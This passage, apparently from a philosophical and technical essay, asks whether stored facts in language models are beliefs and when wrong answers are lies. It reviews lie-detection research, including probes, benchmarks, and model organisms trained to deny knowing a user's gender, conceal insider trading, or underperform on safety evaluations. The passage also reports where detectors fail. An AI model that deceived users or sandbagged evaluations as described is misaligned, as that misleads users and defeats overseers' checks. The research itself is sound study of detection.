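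In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) used linear probes to test all four standards on activations, in the residual stream and in the outputs of single attention heads. The results were most encouraging for the attention heads, which the title refers to. The table compares their findings with what the evidence about stored facts suggests when we apply the same standards to weights.

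| Standard | Activations, according to Mendozza and Søgaard | Facts in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Strong in large models | High: GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the Wikipedia facts in one test |
| Coherence | Moderate | Often good for rewordings, poor for reversed and combined facts |
| Uniformity | Good if the probe learns from varied data | No known mark for truth |
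| Use | Steering reliably changes behaviour | Edits change answers but often not what follows from them |

These results support the view that activations contain beliefs, but the evidence is weakest on coherence. Probes of this kind read the activations while the model processes a given statement. They show that the model distinguishes true statements from false ones during processing, which is closer to making a judgment than to already having a belief. Friedman and Duede add that activations that seem to represent truth could equally represent what the model merely accepts, and that labels such as "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts" would fit much of the same data.

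Uniformity raises the most serious problem for weights. A model has probably learned that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street and that the British prime minister lives in Downing Street. Nothing suggests that the weights store the two links differently, yet the model should believe only one of them as a fact about the real world. A matrix like the one in the two-fact example links one vector to another without marking the link as fact, fiction or somebody else's mistake. The difference may lie in the cue, if the vector for "Sherlock Holmes" also carries the information that he is a character in a story. In that case the weights hold the content, and the model's attitude to it appears only when a forward pass combines the content with the cue. This supports the representationalist's claim that a stored fact is not yet a belief. A dispositionalist can reply that the model is already disposed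 to treat Holmes as fictional, and that the attitude is nothing more than this disposition.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time. They note that beliefs could change during training, when the weights change, or during a conversation, when the model reads something new. They hesitate to require stability across training, but suggest that it may be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation. They therefore give standards for whether a model has a belief at a given moment, but not for whether a later belief is the same one.

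### Otto's notebook

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that if Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, Otto believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

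Clark and Chalmers don't count every written record as a belief. They count what is in Otto's notebook because he always has it with him, can get information from it easily, and trusts what he finds without checking. Otto also endorsed the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason, but they doubt that belief requires this, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

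A model's weights are present whenever it runs, so they meet the first condition better than any notebook does. The model also usually relies on what it recalls without checking, though one that reasons in writing can reject its first answer. Some facts are easy to access, and the model can state them however the question is worded, but it can state others only after long reasoning. It is doubtful that facts in the weights meet the fourth condition, because ordinary training adjusts the weights to fit a text whether or not the model has any reason to trust it. Editing the weights so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin is a clear case of tampering with memory.

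Otto reads his notebook and would still be Otto if he lost it. The best candidate for a reader of the weights is the rest of the network, which itself consists mostly of weights, and a model without its weights could do nothing. In this respect the weights are more like Inga's memory than like Otto's notebook. When Inga thinks of the museum, the address comes to mind without a small reader in her head to look it up, and she uses it to decide where to walk. A model recalls a fact in much the same way, and much of what finds and uses the fact is itself in the weights.

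A sentence in the prompt, or a database the model can search, resembles Otto's notebook more closely than the weights do. Both store information in ordinary sentences outside the weights, and both can be replaced without changing the model. Many philosophers reject Clark and Chalmers's conclusion because they think a notebook is a tool rather than part of a mind. That objection counts against treating a database as the model's beliefs, but not against treating the weights that way.

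A remaining difference is that Otto's notebook contains the sentence "The Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street", whereas the weights contain no sentences. Suppose Otto exchanges the notebook for a device that stores all his information in one large matrix and displays the address when he enters the museum's name. If he uses the device in the same way and it is as reliable, Clark and Chalmers have no reason to change their verdict, because their argument depends on what the store does for Otto, not on its format. But suppose the device can't tell him which museum is on 53rd Street when he enters the street. He can still plan his visit, so it would be strange to deny that he believes the museum is there. He just can't use this belief if he is standing on 53rd Street and wondering what there is to see.

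## Whether a model can lie about a fact it did not recall

Suppose a passer-by asks Otto whether there is a museum on 53rd Street. He enters the street into his device, but it can only search by a museum's name, so he finds nothing and says no. If he believes that the Museum of Modern Art is there, his answer contradicts his belief. Yet he was trying to tell the truth, and nobody would call him a liar. A language model is in a similar position when it gives a wrong answer although its weights store the right one. Whether it has lied depends on what kind of conflict between speech and belief counts as a lie.

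### The traditional definition

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the traditional definition of lying, which has four conditions. The speaker must make a statement, believe that it is false, address it to someone, and intend that person to believe it.

The second condition concerns what the speaker believes, whether or not the statement is false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. By the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied, while a politician who sincerely but wrongly says that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction is not lying. So whether a model's answer is right doesn't determine whether it lied.

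Some philosophers think a speaker can lie without believing that the statement is false. Thomas Carson thinks it is enough that the speaker doesn't believe it to be true, and Seana Shiffrin thinks that people lie when they assert without qualification something they are agnostic about. On these views, a model might lie about a fact it never stored. If it doesn't know where a minor politician was born and names a likely town, it might not believe that the answer is right, even if it doesn't believe that the answer is wrong.

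Neither version specifies whether the speaker's belief must be active when they speak. In *Lying and self-defeating prophecies*, Freitag (2024) argues that liars must believe that their statement will be false if they make it, but in a footnote he sets aside the question of when they must believe this. The timing seldom matters for people, who usually recall a belief when its subject comes up, but it matters a great deal for models, which often fail to recall facts they have stored.

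### Belief and judgment

In *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying What You Think*, Pepp uses "untruthfulness" for the conflict between thought and speech that every lie involves, and tests several accounts of it. The simplest is that speakers are untruthful if they say something they believe to be false.

Her first difficult case is a British professor who, deep down, thinks British degrees are better than foreign ones. This belief affects whom she hires and how she writes references, but she isn't aware of it. She has looked at the evidence and consciously judges that foreign degrees are just as good. When a newspaper asks her to compare British and American universities, she says British universities are the best in the world, hoping to prevent cuts to their funding. The professor seems to be lying, although deep down she believes what she says.

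One might reply that the professor believes both things, so she believes her statement is false. Pepp answers that she would then also be untruthful if she told the newspaper that the degrees were equally good, since deep down she believes that is false too.

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is surprised when a black student says something insightful, and a black job applicant has to do more than a white one to convince her that they are intelligent. Schwitzgebel thinks we should say neither that she believes the races are equally intelligent nor that she doesn't, and should instead describe which of the relevant dispositions she has.

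Other philosophers hold that what a person believes depends either on her everyday reactions or on her considered judgment. If it depends on everyday reactions, the simple account makes Juliet a liar whenever she defends equality, though she is sincere. If it depends on considered judgment, she is truthful and the British professor is lying. These verdicts are right, but we reach them by looking at what each woman judges at the time, rather than at the wider pattern of dispositions that most accounts of belief include.

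Krstic (2025), in *Lying by Asserting What You Believe is True*, supports this conclusion with the example of people who recognise their own delusions. A man might believe that he is Hitler while judging that he can't be, because Hitler is dead. On Krstic's view, he would be lying if he told people that he was Hitler, even though he believes it.

Schwitzgebel's forgetful driver, Ben, is closer to a model that fails to recall a fact. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but he drives towards it as usual the next two mornings. Schwitzgebel thinks Ben knows all along that the bridge is closed, because he takes knowledge to be a capacity and belief to be a tendency, which Ben has only in part. Even if Ben does know, he would be making an honest mistake if he told a passenger on the way that the bridge was open, because he takes it to be open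 when he answers. If whether an answer is a lie depends on what the speaker judges to be true at the time, a model is also honest when it answers wrongly because it did not recall the right answer from its weights.

Unnsteinsson argues in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes* that unconscious states, and not only judgments, can determine what speakers mean and whether they are sincere. Even if he is right, an unconscious state presumably has to help produce the utterance to have this effect. A model's state can do that even when the model can't report it, as when Claude used a character count to break its lines. A fact the model failed to recall did not help produce the utterance, so it would not make the utterance insincere.

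### Being disposed to dissent, and actually dissenting

Pepp's second account holds that speakers are untruthful if they say something they are disposed to dissent from, meaning they would reject it in their own thinking if they considered whether it was true. This account correctly counts the British professor as untruthful, because she would reject her own statement if she thought about it.

Defining untruthfulness by a speaker's disposition to dissent from what she says runs into trouble with an example from Chalmers. Sue knows that Phosphorus, the morning star, is a planet, but she thinks that Hesperus, the evening star, is not. To deceive John, she tells him that Hesperus is a planet. Both names refer to Venus, so she would reject the claim under one name and accept it under the other. She was clearly untruthful, but it is unclear whether she is disposed to dissent from what she said.

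Pepp adds an everyday version. On the bus, Sue sees a man from behind with a bag of beach gear and concludes that he is skipping work. Later she tells her boss that her rival Tom has gone to the beach, although she has just seen him in his office. The man on the bus was Tom, who was returning the gear to a colleague. So Sue believed of Tom, without recognizing him, that he was skipping work, yet she is plainly lying to her boss.

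Whether speakers would dissent from a sentence doesn't always settle whether they are untruthful in using it. In a case from the philosopher Saul Kripke, Peter has heard of a musician called Paderewski and a politician called Paderewski and doesn't realise that they are one man. If he says "Paderewski is musically talented" to mislead someone about the politician, he is untruthful, even though he would accept that sentence when thinking of the musician and reject it only when thinking of the politician.

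A more refined account would ask whether speakers would dissent from what they said, given their complete way of thinking about the subject at the time. Pepp responds with the example of an anxious dinner host who has heard that his guest Isaac is a vegetarian, which is the main thing he knows about him. The host notices that nobody has passed Isaac the steak and says, "Isaac might like some meat." He is thinking of Isaac as a vegetarian when he says this, and in a calmer moment he would reject it. But he isn't lying, because he is too flustered to connect the two thoughts.

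On the third account, speakers must actually dissent while they speak. This requires the belief to be active, which the traditional definition seems to have left out, but it isn't enough for lying either. Peter might truthfully tell John that Paderewski is musically talented, meaning the musician, while thinking that the politician of the same name has no talent. He then rejects the sentence he sincerely utters. Similarly, the host could be reminding himself that Isaac eats no meat as he offers him some.

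Pepp also changes the story so that the host lies without being disposed to dissent from what he says. The host is still worried that Isaac has had no meat, and he sees that another guest has noticed too. To put her at ease, he whispers that Isaac doesn't want any. He means this as a white lie, though with a moment's thought he would agree that it is true. Similarly, suppose that a model trying to fail a test recalled BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58 bus and deliberately answered "Volvo". Its answer would be untruthful even though it agreed with the fact in its weights.

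Pepp concludes that untruthfulness involves a close connection between speaking and the thinking that motivates and sustains it, though she doesn't find a definition that captures this connection. Her conclusion suggests why an unrecalled fact can't make an answer a lie, since the fact isn't part of the thinking behind the answer. An unrecalled fact can still interfere with an answer, as the pairing of Japan with Tokyo does in the two-fact matrix when someone asks about France, but this doesn't make it a reason for the answer.

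### Whether a liar has to know the truth

Some philosophers think that liars must know that what they say is false. Marsili rejects this view in *Lying*. According to one argument for it, people should assert only what they know, and a liar is someone who cheats by knowingly breaking this rule. Marsili replies that someone can knowingly break the rule by asserting something they are aware they don't know, without knowing that it is false.

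He also gives counterexamples. Pinocchio and Bucocchio have each put 20 liras in a hidden pocket of a schoolbag, and each tells a friend who wants 15 liras back that he doesn't have the money. Bucocchio's pocket has a hole, and a few coins have fallen out. He still has more than 15 liras, but his belief that he has enough is now right by luck, so most philosophers would deny that he knows it. If lying required knowledge, only Pinocchio would have lied, though both did the same thing for the same reason.

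Whether lying requires knowledge or only belief matters for models that have learned falsehoods. Suppose a model trained on invented documents believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, and tells a user it is in Paris to mislead them. Nobody can know something false, so the model doesn't know that the tower isn't in Paris. It therefore hasn't lied if lying requires knowledge, but it has if belief is enough. Its answer would then be a true lie, like Ibbieta's in Sartre's "The Wall".

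If Schwitzgebel is right that Ben knows throughout that the bridge is closed, then the knowledge condition, taken literally, would also make Ben's "yes" untruthful. Defenders of the condition could reply that a cheat has to be using the knowledge, but then they too need an account of what it takes for a stored fact to be in use.

Marsili thinks liars need not always believe that their statement is false. A cook who is fairly sure that he put nutmeg in a curry lies if he tells a guest with a mild intolerance that he didn't, although he only thinks his statement is probably false. One condition that covers this case is that liars must be more confident that their statement is false than that it is true. By Hofweber's measure of credence, a model meets this condition if it asserts a claim that it is more likely to reject than to accept when asked. By that measure, Gemma did not meet it when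 it answered "BMW", which it also rated as almost certainly correct. But a probe on its activations favoured the right answers, so whether Gemma met the condition depends on which measure we accept as its confidence.

### Six cases

The table applies Pepp's three accounts to six wrong answers. It assumes that the speaker is making a real statement to someone, not writing a story or playing a part. It also assumes that facts in the weights can count as beliefs, since a model without beliefs can't lie.

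| Case | Believes the answer is false? | Disposed to dissent from it? | Actually dissents? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A witness who has forgotten | Perhaps, if the memory survives | Only if reminded | No | Honest error |
| A slip of the tongue | Yes | Yes | Often | Not a lie |
| A model that fails a reversed question | Perhaps | Only given the other name | No | Honest error |
| A model that recalls the fact and contradicts it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untruthful |
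| A model trained into a false answer | Partly | Depends on the question | Not if the true answer stays in the weights | Usually an honest error |
| A model that would recall the fact if it checked | Perhaps | Yes, after checking | No | Not a lie, perhaps careless |

A witness saw a red car and testifies a year later that it was blue. If a photograph would bring the memory back, a dispositionalist might say that she still partly believes the car was red. We still wouldn't convict her of perjury, because she reported the only memory she could recall. This is a good reason to reject any account on which a surviving memory is enough to make a false answer untruthful.

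Someone who says "turn left" while thinking "right" meets all three conditions, and they may be rejecting "left" as they say it. They haven't lied, because they didn't mean to say "left". Models can make a similar mistake, because a program often samples the next token at random from the model's probabilities. With the probabilities in the two-fact matrix, it would answer "Tokyo" to the question about France about 40 per cent of the time. In such a case, recall may have worked and the random draw produced the wrong city.

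Suppose that a model can say who Valentina Tereshkova was but, when asked the reversed question of who was the first woman in space, answers "Sally Ride". In one of Pepp's cases about names, Sue is untruthful about Hesperus because she rejects her claim in the way she is thinking of it, even though she would accept it under another name. By the same reasoning, the fact that the model would reject its claim if someone had first mentioned Tereshkova shouldn't make it untruthful, since it does not reject "Sally Ride was the first woman in space" in the form in which it produced the sentence.

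The fourth case is the only one in which all three accounts and our intuitions agree, but it is hard to recognise. A recalled fact counts as dissent only if the model treats it as true and relevant to the question, so finding the right answer in the activations isn't enough. A model that reads a novel in which Lyon is the capital of France may carry "Paris" in its activations while it truthfully reports what the novel says. The word "Spanish" was active in Claude while it continued a Spanish passage, but had no effect on the continuation. We would have good evidence of dissent if the model used "Paris" to plan a journey to the French government's offices, told the user "Lyon", and changed its false answer when researchers changed the fact it had recalled.

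Training can produce a false answer in two ways. It may replace or bypass the old fact, so that the forward pass leads straight to the new answer. This seems to happen when an edit makes GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for toothache but still recommend a dentist for tooth pain. The edited model's dispositions are split, like Juliet's, but the forward pass for toothache may contain nothing that conflicts with the answer. Training may instead reward the model for giving the false answer while it still recalls the true one, and then the fourth verdict applies. The same training data could in principle have either effect, so knowing how developers trained a model isn't enough to tell which one occurred.

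When such training causes a model to make an honest error, someone else may still have lied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can lie to other people through things that aren't people, for example by entering false answers into a bank's cash machine. Similarly, a developer who trained a model to tell customers something the developer knew to be false would be lying to them through the model.

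The second account gives the wrong result in the last case. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the right answer about Mary Engle Pennington only after a long stretch of filler. If we judge dissent by what one would think on considering the question, the model was disposed to dissent from its first answer. But so was the dinner host, who would have corrected himself in a calmer moment. His case shows that an honest answer isn't a lie just because the speaker would have corrected it, though the speaker perhaps should have taken more care.

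### Carelessness and indifference to the truth

English law has long distinguished carelessness from deceit. In Derry v Peek (1889), the directors of a tramway company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. That right depended on the consent of the Board of Trade, which the directors assumed they would get but the Board mostly refused. The House of Lords held that the directors hadn't committed deceit, because they honestly believed what they had said, however careless they had been. It would have been deceit if they had known the statement was false, had not believed it, or had been reckless about whether it was true.

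A wrong answer is negligent only if someone had a duty to check it and was able to. If the user or developer has switched off written reasoning, the model answers at once and has no chance to check, so any negligence is theirs. It makes more sense to call the model negligent when it decides how long to reason and has some warning that it might be wrong, such as Gemma's signal for unfamiliar names. A doctor who doubts a dose and doesn't look it up is negligent, because we expect doctors to act on such doubts. It is less clear that a model has duties, but its developers can have a duty to make it act on its warnings.

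In "On Bullshit" (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes bullshitting from lying. In his view, a liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead others away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, only whether it serves his purpose. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the country's divinely guided founders. The orator wants people to think of him as a patriot and isn't trying to deceive them about American history.

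In "ChatGPT is Bullshit" (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT produces bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, because a system designed to produce convincing text is indifferent to the truth even when it gets things right. They therefore consider "hallucination" a misleading name for its errors. They call text produced with this indifference soft bullshit. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and they are less sure that ChatGPT has such intentions. In "Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential" (2024), Sarah Fisher accepts that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but argues that a model with suitable safeguards needn't do this.

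The evidence on recall favours Fisher. Whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers or declines depends partly on whether it recognises the name in the question. Recognising the name is only a rough guide to whether it can answer correctly, but a process that sometimes withholds answers it can't support isn't wholly indifferent to the truth. We should therefore judge indifference one answer at a time. When GPT-5 gets a question wrong about a fact it has stored, the error comes from much the same process that usually produces right answers. Such an error isn't bullshit, just as a shopkeeper with a poor memory isn't bullshitting when he does his best to recall a price.

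Definitions of bullshit also differ in what they require the speaker to know. Marsili reports a proposal by Ben Holguín that speakers bullshit if they know that they don't know whether what they say is true. Few failures of recall would meet that standard, because the model would have to recognise its own ignorance. Frankfurt's account doesn't require this, since someone can be indifferent to the truth without having considered whether they know it.

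"Machine Bullshit" (Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's indifference to the truth with an index that is high when the model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would score as low as an honest one, which fits Frankfurt's point that liars need to keep track of the truth.

### The intention to deceive

Besides the belief condition, the traditional definition of lying requires an intention to deceive, so a model that recalls a fact and contradicts it may still not be lying. A speaker who intends to deceive someone wants them to believe something, which requires some view of what they already believe and how the statement will affect them. Recalling "Paris" and writing "Lyon" doesn't establish that a model has such a view or intention.

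Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. The Stanford entry describes a witness at a violent criminal's trial who gives false testimony only to avoid being killed, and who neither expects nor wants anyone to believe it. Many philosophers say that this is still a lie. Fallis (2009) argues in *What is Lying?* that lying is saying what you believe to be false when you believe that a norm against doing so is in effect. This definition would exclude actors and novelists without requiring an intention to deceive.

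Liars need not aim to say something false. Pepp imagines someone who claims to have received a PhD at the age of ten because everyone else in the conversation is bragging. He would be delighted if the claim were true, but he is willing to say something false to impress people. She thinks many, if not most, lies are of this kind. A model that flatters a user may also not be aiming to say something false, but that alone wouldn't show that it isn't lying.

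Fallis's definition of lying doesn't require an intention to deceive, but it still requires the model to believe that it is in a conversation where people are supposed to tell the truth. If human raters consistently preferred "Lyon", and training taught a model to write this whenever it recalled "Paris", the model would meet the belief condition each time. But it might have no view about what the user would come to believe, or about whether it ought to be truthful in that conversation.

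## Which level a lie detector should read

To test a lie detector, researchers need answers already sorted into lies and honest replies, so they must first decide what counts as a lie. A detector can read the activations while the model makes its assertion. It can also compare the assertion with the model's answer to the same question when nothing encourages a falsehood, or test what the weights store. These methods can disagree about whether a false answer is a lie.

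### A thousand false answers

In an invented example, a company collects 1,000 false answers from a model. In 600 cases the weights never stored the fact. In 250 they stored it but the model didn't recall it, and in 150 the model recalled the fact and contradicted it. A perfect detector that checks the activations for facts the answer contradicts would flag 150 answers, and a perfect test for facts stored in the weights would flag 400.

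The company could also ask every question again under neutral conditions. Suppose the model then gives the right answer in all 150 cases where it had contradicted a recalled fact, and in 100 of the 250 where recall had failed. Comparing the two sets of answers would flag these 150 and 100 cases, 250 in total.

| A false answer is a lie if it contradicts | Lies | Activation detector | Neutral question | Stored-knowledge test |
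|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the model recalled | 150 | No errors | 100 false alarms | 250 false alarms |
| The answer the model normally gives | 250 | 100 missed | No errors | 150 false alarms |
| Any fact in the weights | 400 | 250 missed | 150 missed | No errors |

Better engineering can't remove these errors, because each detector already measures its target perfectly. If a lie requires a recalled belief, as the case of the forgetful witness suggests, 62.5 per cent of the answers that the stored-knowledge test flags are honest errors. If a stored fact is enough for a lie, whether or not it is recalled, the activation detector catches only 37.5 per cent of the lies.

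Researchers define lying differently. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a false statement as a lie only if the model knows in that context that it is lying. According to the paper, some earlier work counted a false statement as a lie if the model held the contradictory belief in any context. Detection rates from the two kinds of study aren't directly comparable.

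### What a probe learns from its labels

A probe learns whatever best separates the two groups of examples in its training data, whether its developers call it a truth probe or a deception probe.

Researchers train a truth probe on statements labelled true or false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained one in 2023 and titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes broke down on negated statements, and replied that there was still no lie detector for language models. Later researchers have trained probes on both affirmative and negated statements, but the labels still record only whether a statement is true, so a lie and a sincere mistake are both labelled false. The probe can distinguish them only if the model's activations represent the lie as false but not the mistake.

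The best-known deception probe comes from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes how they train it:

1. They take a factual statement, such as one about the blue whale, and pair it with two system prompts, one asking for honesty and one for dishonesty.
2. They feed the statement to the model as if the model had written it, once after each prompt.
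3. They record the activations at one layer for every token of the statement except the last five.
4. They train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict from these activations which prompt came first.

Leaving out the last tokens stops the probe from learning whether the statement is true. At "The blue whale is the", the model hasn't reached "largest" or "smallest", so the probe has to use whatever the prompt changed in the activations. The label therefore means "someone told the model to be dishonest". The model didn't choose any of the words, so it didn't lie in the training examples, and the probe's developers have to rely on the same signal appearing when a model lies without being told to.

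The two kinds of probe might disagree about failures of recall. A truth probe usually reads the activations after the answer is complete, and one such probe ranked "Volvo Buses" above Gemma's own answer, "BMW". A truth probe might therefore flag some of the 250 honest errors in the invented example. A deception probe is less likely to flag them, because the model had no instruction or motive to deceive.

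### Prompted lies and trained lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probes on Llama 3.3 70B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they tested the probes on unfamiliar material, in which the model concealed insider trading or underperformed on safety evaluations. Researchers usually report such results as an AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for the original study.

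A detector also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a reply as deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary replies and reported that the probe then caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the published code calculated the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole replies. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of the lies in a role-playing test.

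Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains replies from open models, each labelled honest or a lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes several of its settings. In one, the system prompt tells the model to deceive the user about whether a statement is true. In another, a user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing the answer, or picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In a third, the model says the opposite of what it normally says about itself. Cooney and colleagues report that the Apollo probe performed near chance in many of these settings.

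They suspected that the tests were partly at fault. Researchers often study lying with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a bad behaviour. If someone trains a model to say that the sky is green, the model may come to believe it, or may only learn to produce the words. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

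They therefore trained 13 of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion weights. Some learned to treat the user as a woman, or as a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, one wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When asked the user's gender directly, it reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then replied that it had no information. This is close to the clearest case of untruthfulness, since the model used a fact for one task and contradicted it in another. On new tasks where gender mattered, the versions based on the newer Qwen model relied on the trained belief 78 per cent of the time.

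The researchers tested four detectors on these models and on models they had only prompted to lie. The first is the Apollo probe. The second, their own, reads the model's activations where it answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?" The third uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes/no questions. The fourth is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the whole transcript, including the written reasoning. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the first three. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

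| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only replies where the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. The Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so some of its failure probably came from its threshold, which was set on ordinary replies.

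Training the lie into the weights seems to have mattered for only one of the two probes. When Cooney and colleagues prompted a model without this fine-tuning to hide the user's gender, the Apollo probe scored 0.5, so it already could not detect this kind of lie. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its decline is more likely to come from the fine-tuning.

Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, all four detectors did better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. But even on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable, the best detector that didn't read the reasoning scored only 0.91. Cooney and colleagues think this might help auditors who have other evidence too, but it is far too weak to support a claim such as "with 95 per cent confidence, this model does not believe that it has a hidden goal".

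Training on genuine lies instead of forced text hasn't solved the problem so far. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies that open models had produced themselves. On new kinds of lies, these detectors barely did better than models that were only instructed to look for lies, and larger instructed models often beat them.

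### Truth, obedience and likelihood

A probe can score well for the wrong reason, because in most training data the true answer is also the one the model is likely to give and the one its instructions call for. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated these properties by having three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. For each question they also collected the model's true answer as an ordinary assistant, which gave 8,916 replies.

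At first, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by detecting whether the prompt described a character. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a further test, only the false answer obeyed a formatting instruction. For example, the model had to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rate "(13)" as more honest than "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means the probe always rated the true answer as more honest.

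| What the training label records | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | False answer obeys the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a statement is true | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Whether the prompt asked for honesty or dishonesty | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Whether a role-played speaker was honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Whether the reply before "Did you lie?" was a lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
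| Whether an answer is true, including when the prompt demands a false one | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes come from earlier work, and in the last test they mostly gave the wrong sum the higher honesty score. Von Klinski and colleagues built the fifth probe to remove these confusions, so its success on the format test is unsurprising. Its score on the characters is better evidence, because none of them were in its training data. The researchers expect that more confusions remain.

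*The Truth Was Never Gone* explains how a truth probe can score below chance. If researchers train the probe only on tasks where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer and the answer the task prescribes are the same in every example, so the probe could be tracking either. When the task then calls for deception, the two answers are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. The AUROC of 0.374 for truth that one earlier study found is therefore the same result as 0.626 for the prescribed answer. Someone who sees only the first number might conclude that the model no longer represents the truth, when the probe had learned something else. In the final layer, truth probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive tasks reached an AUROC of 1.000, while those trained only on honest tasks scored near zero.

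Von Klinski and colleagues call an answer a lie if it contradicts the model's "default belief", meaning what the ordinary assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. Their labels therefore come from what the model says, not from its activations. By this standard, a model that speaks as a flat-earther is lying, though an actor with the same lines would not be. They chose the standard for safety, because a falsehood can harm a user whatever the model's internal reason for it. Their probe reads activations, but it succeeds when it predicts what the model would say in another conversation.

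### Asking again without the pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives in a separate conversation where it is under no pressure to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. This definition treats belief as a stable disposition, as Schwitzgebel does, and needs no access to the model's internals.

Each of the 1,500 test cases concerns one proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5 per cent in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to deny the truth, for example by having it work on a press statement. The researchers then ask about the proposition neutrally, three times, and for yes/no propositions they add two indirect questions. A language model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. If the neutral answers conflict, the model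 has "no belief", and its answer under pressure doesn't count as a lie. Evasive answers don't count either.

Across ten leading models of the time, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Models that took more computing power to train had more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). A test that counted only false answers would have mixed these two trends. In the invented example, asking the neutral question shows that the 600 errors about facts the model never stored are not lies, because the model will either repeat its mistake or give inconsistent answers.

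MASK has more difficulty with the 100 answers that the model got wrong because it failed to recall the truth, and then corrected when asked the neutral question, because it labels them as lies. Ren and colleagues checked their labels by asking GPT-4o a follow-up question without the pressure, and its account of whether it had lied agreed with the label in 83.6 per cent of cases. But a follow-up question also gives the model another chance to recall the fact, so "That was false" might be a confession or a correction based on what it has only just recalled.

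Models can also confess to things that are not true of them. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes/no questions about hidden objectives and similar matters to an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, and it falsely confessed four times, once to having a hidden objective.

A neutral question also fails when the model gives the same false answer in every context. The Qwen model that hid the user's gender denied knowing it whenever anyone asked directly, so its answers were consistent. The conflict appeared only in tasks that required the information, such as the French translation. MASK's indirect questions can expose such conflicts, but someone has to think of the right ones.

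Researchers can also try to make the neutral answer more honest. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein et al., 2025) compared ways of doing this on models that state what they believe to be false. The best results came from prompts that encourage honesty and from extra training on general examples of not deceiving. But the extra training changes the weights, so the honest answer may not report what the original model believed.

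### Reading the weights

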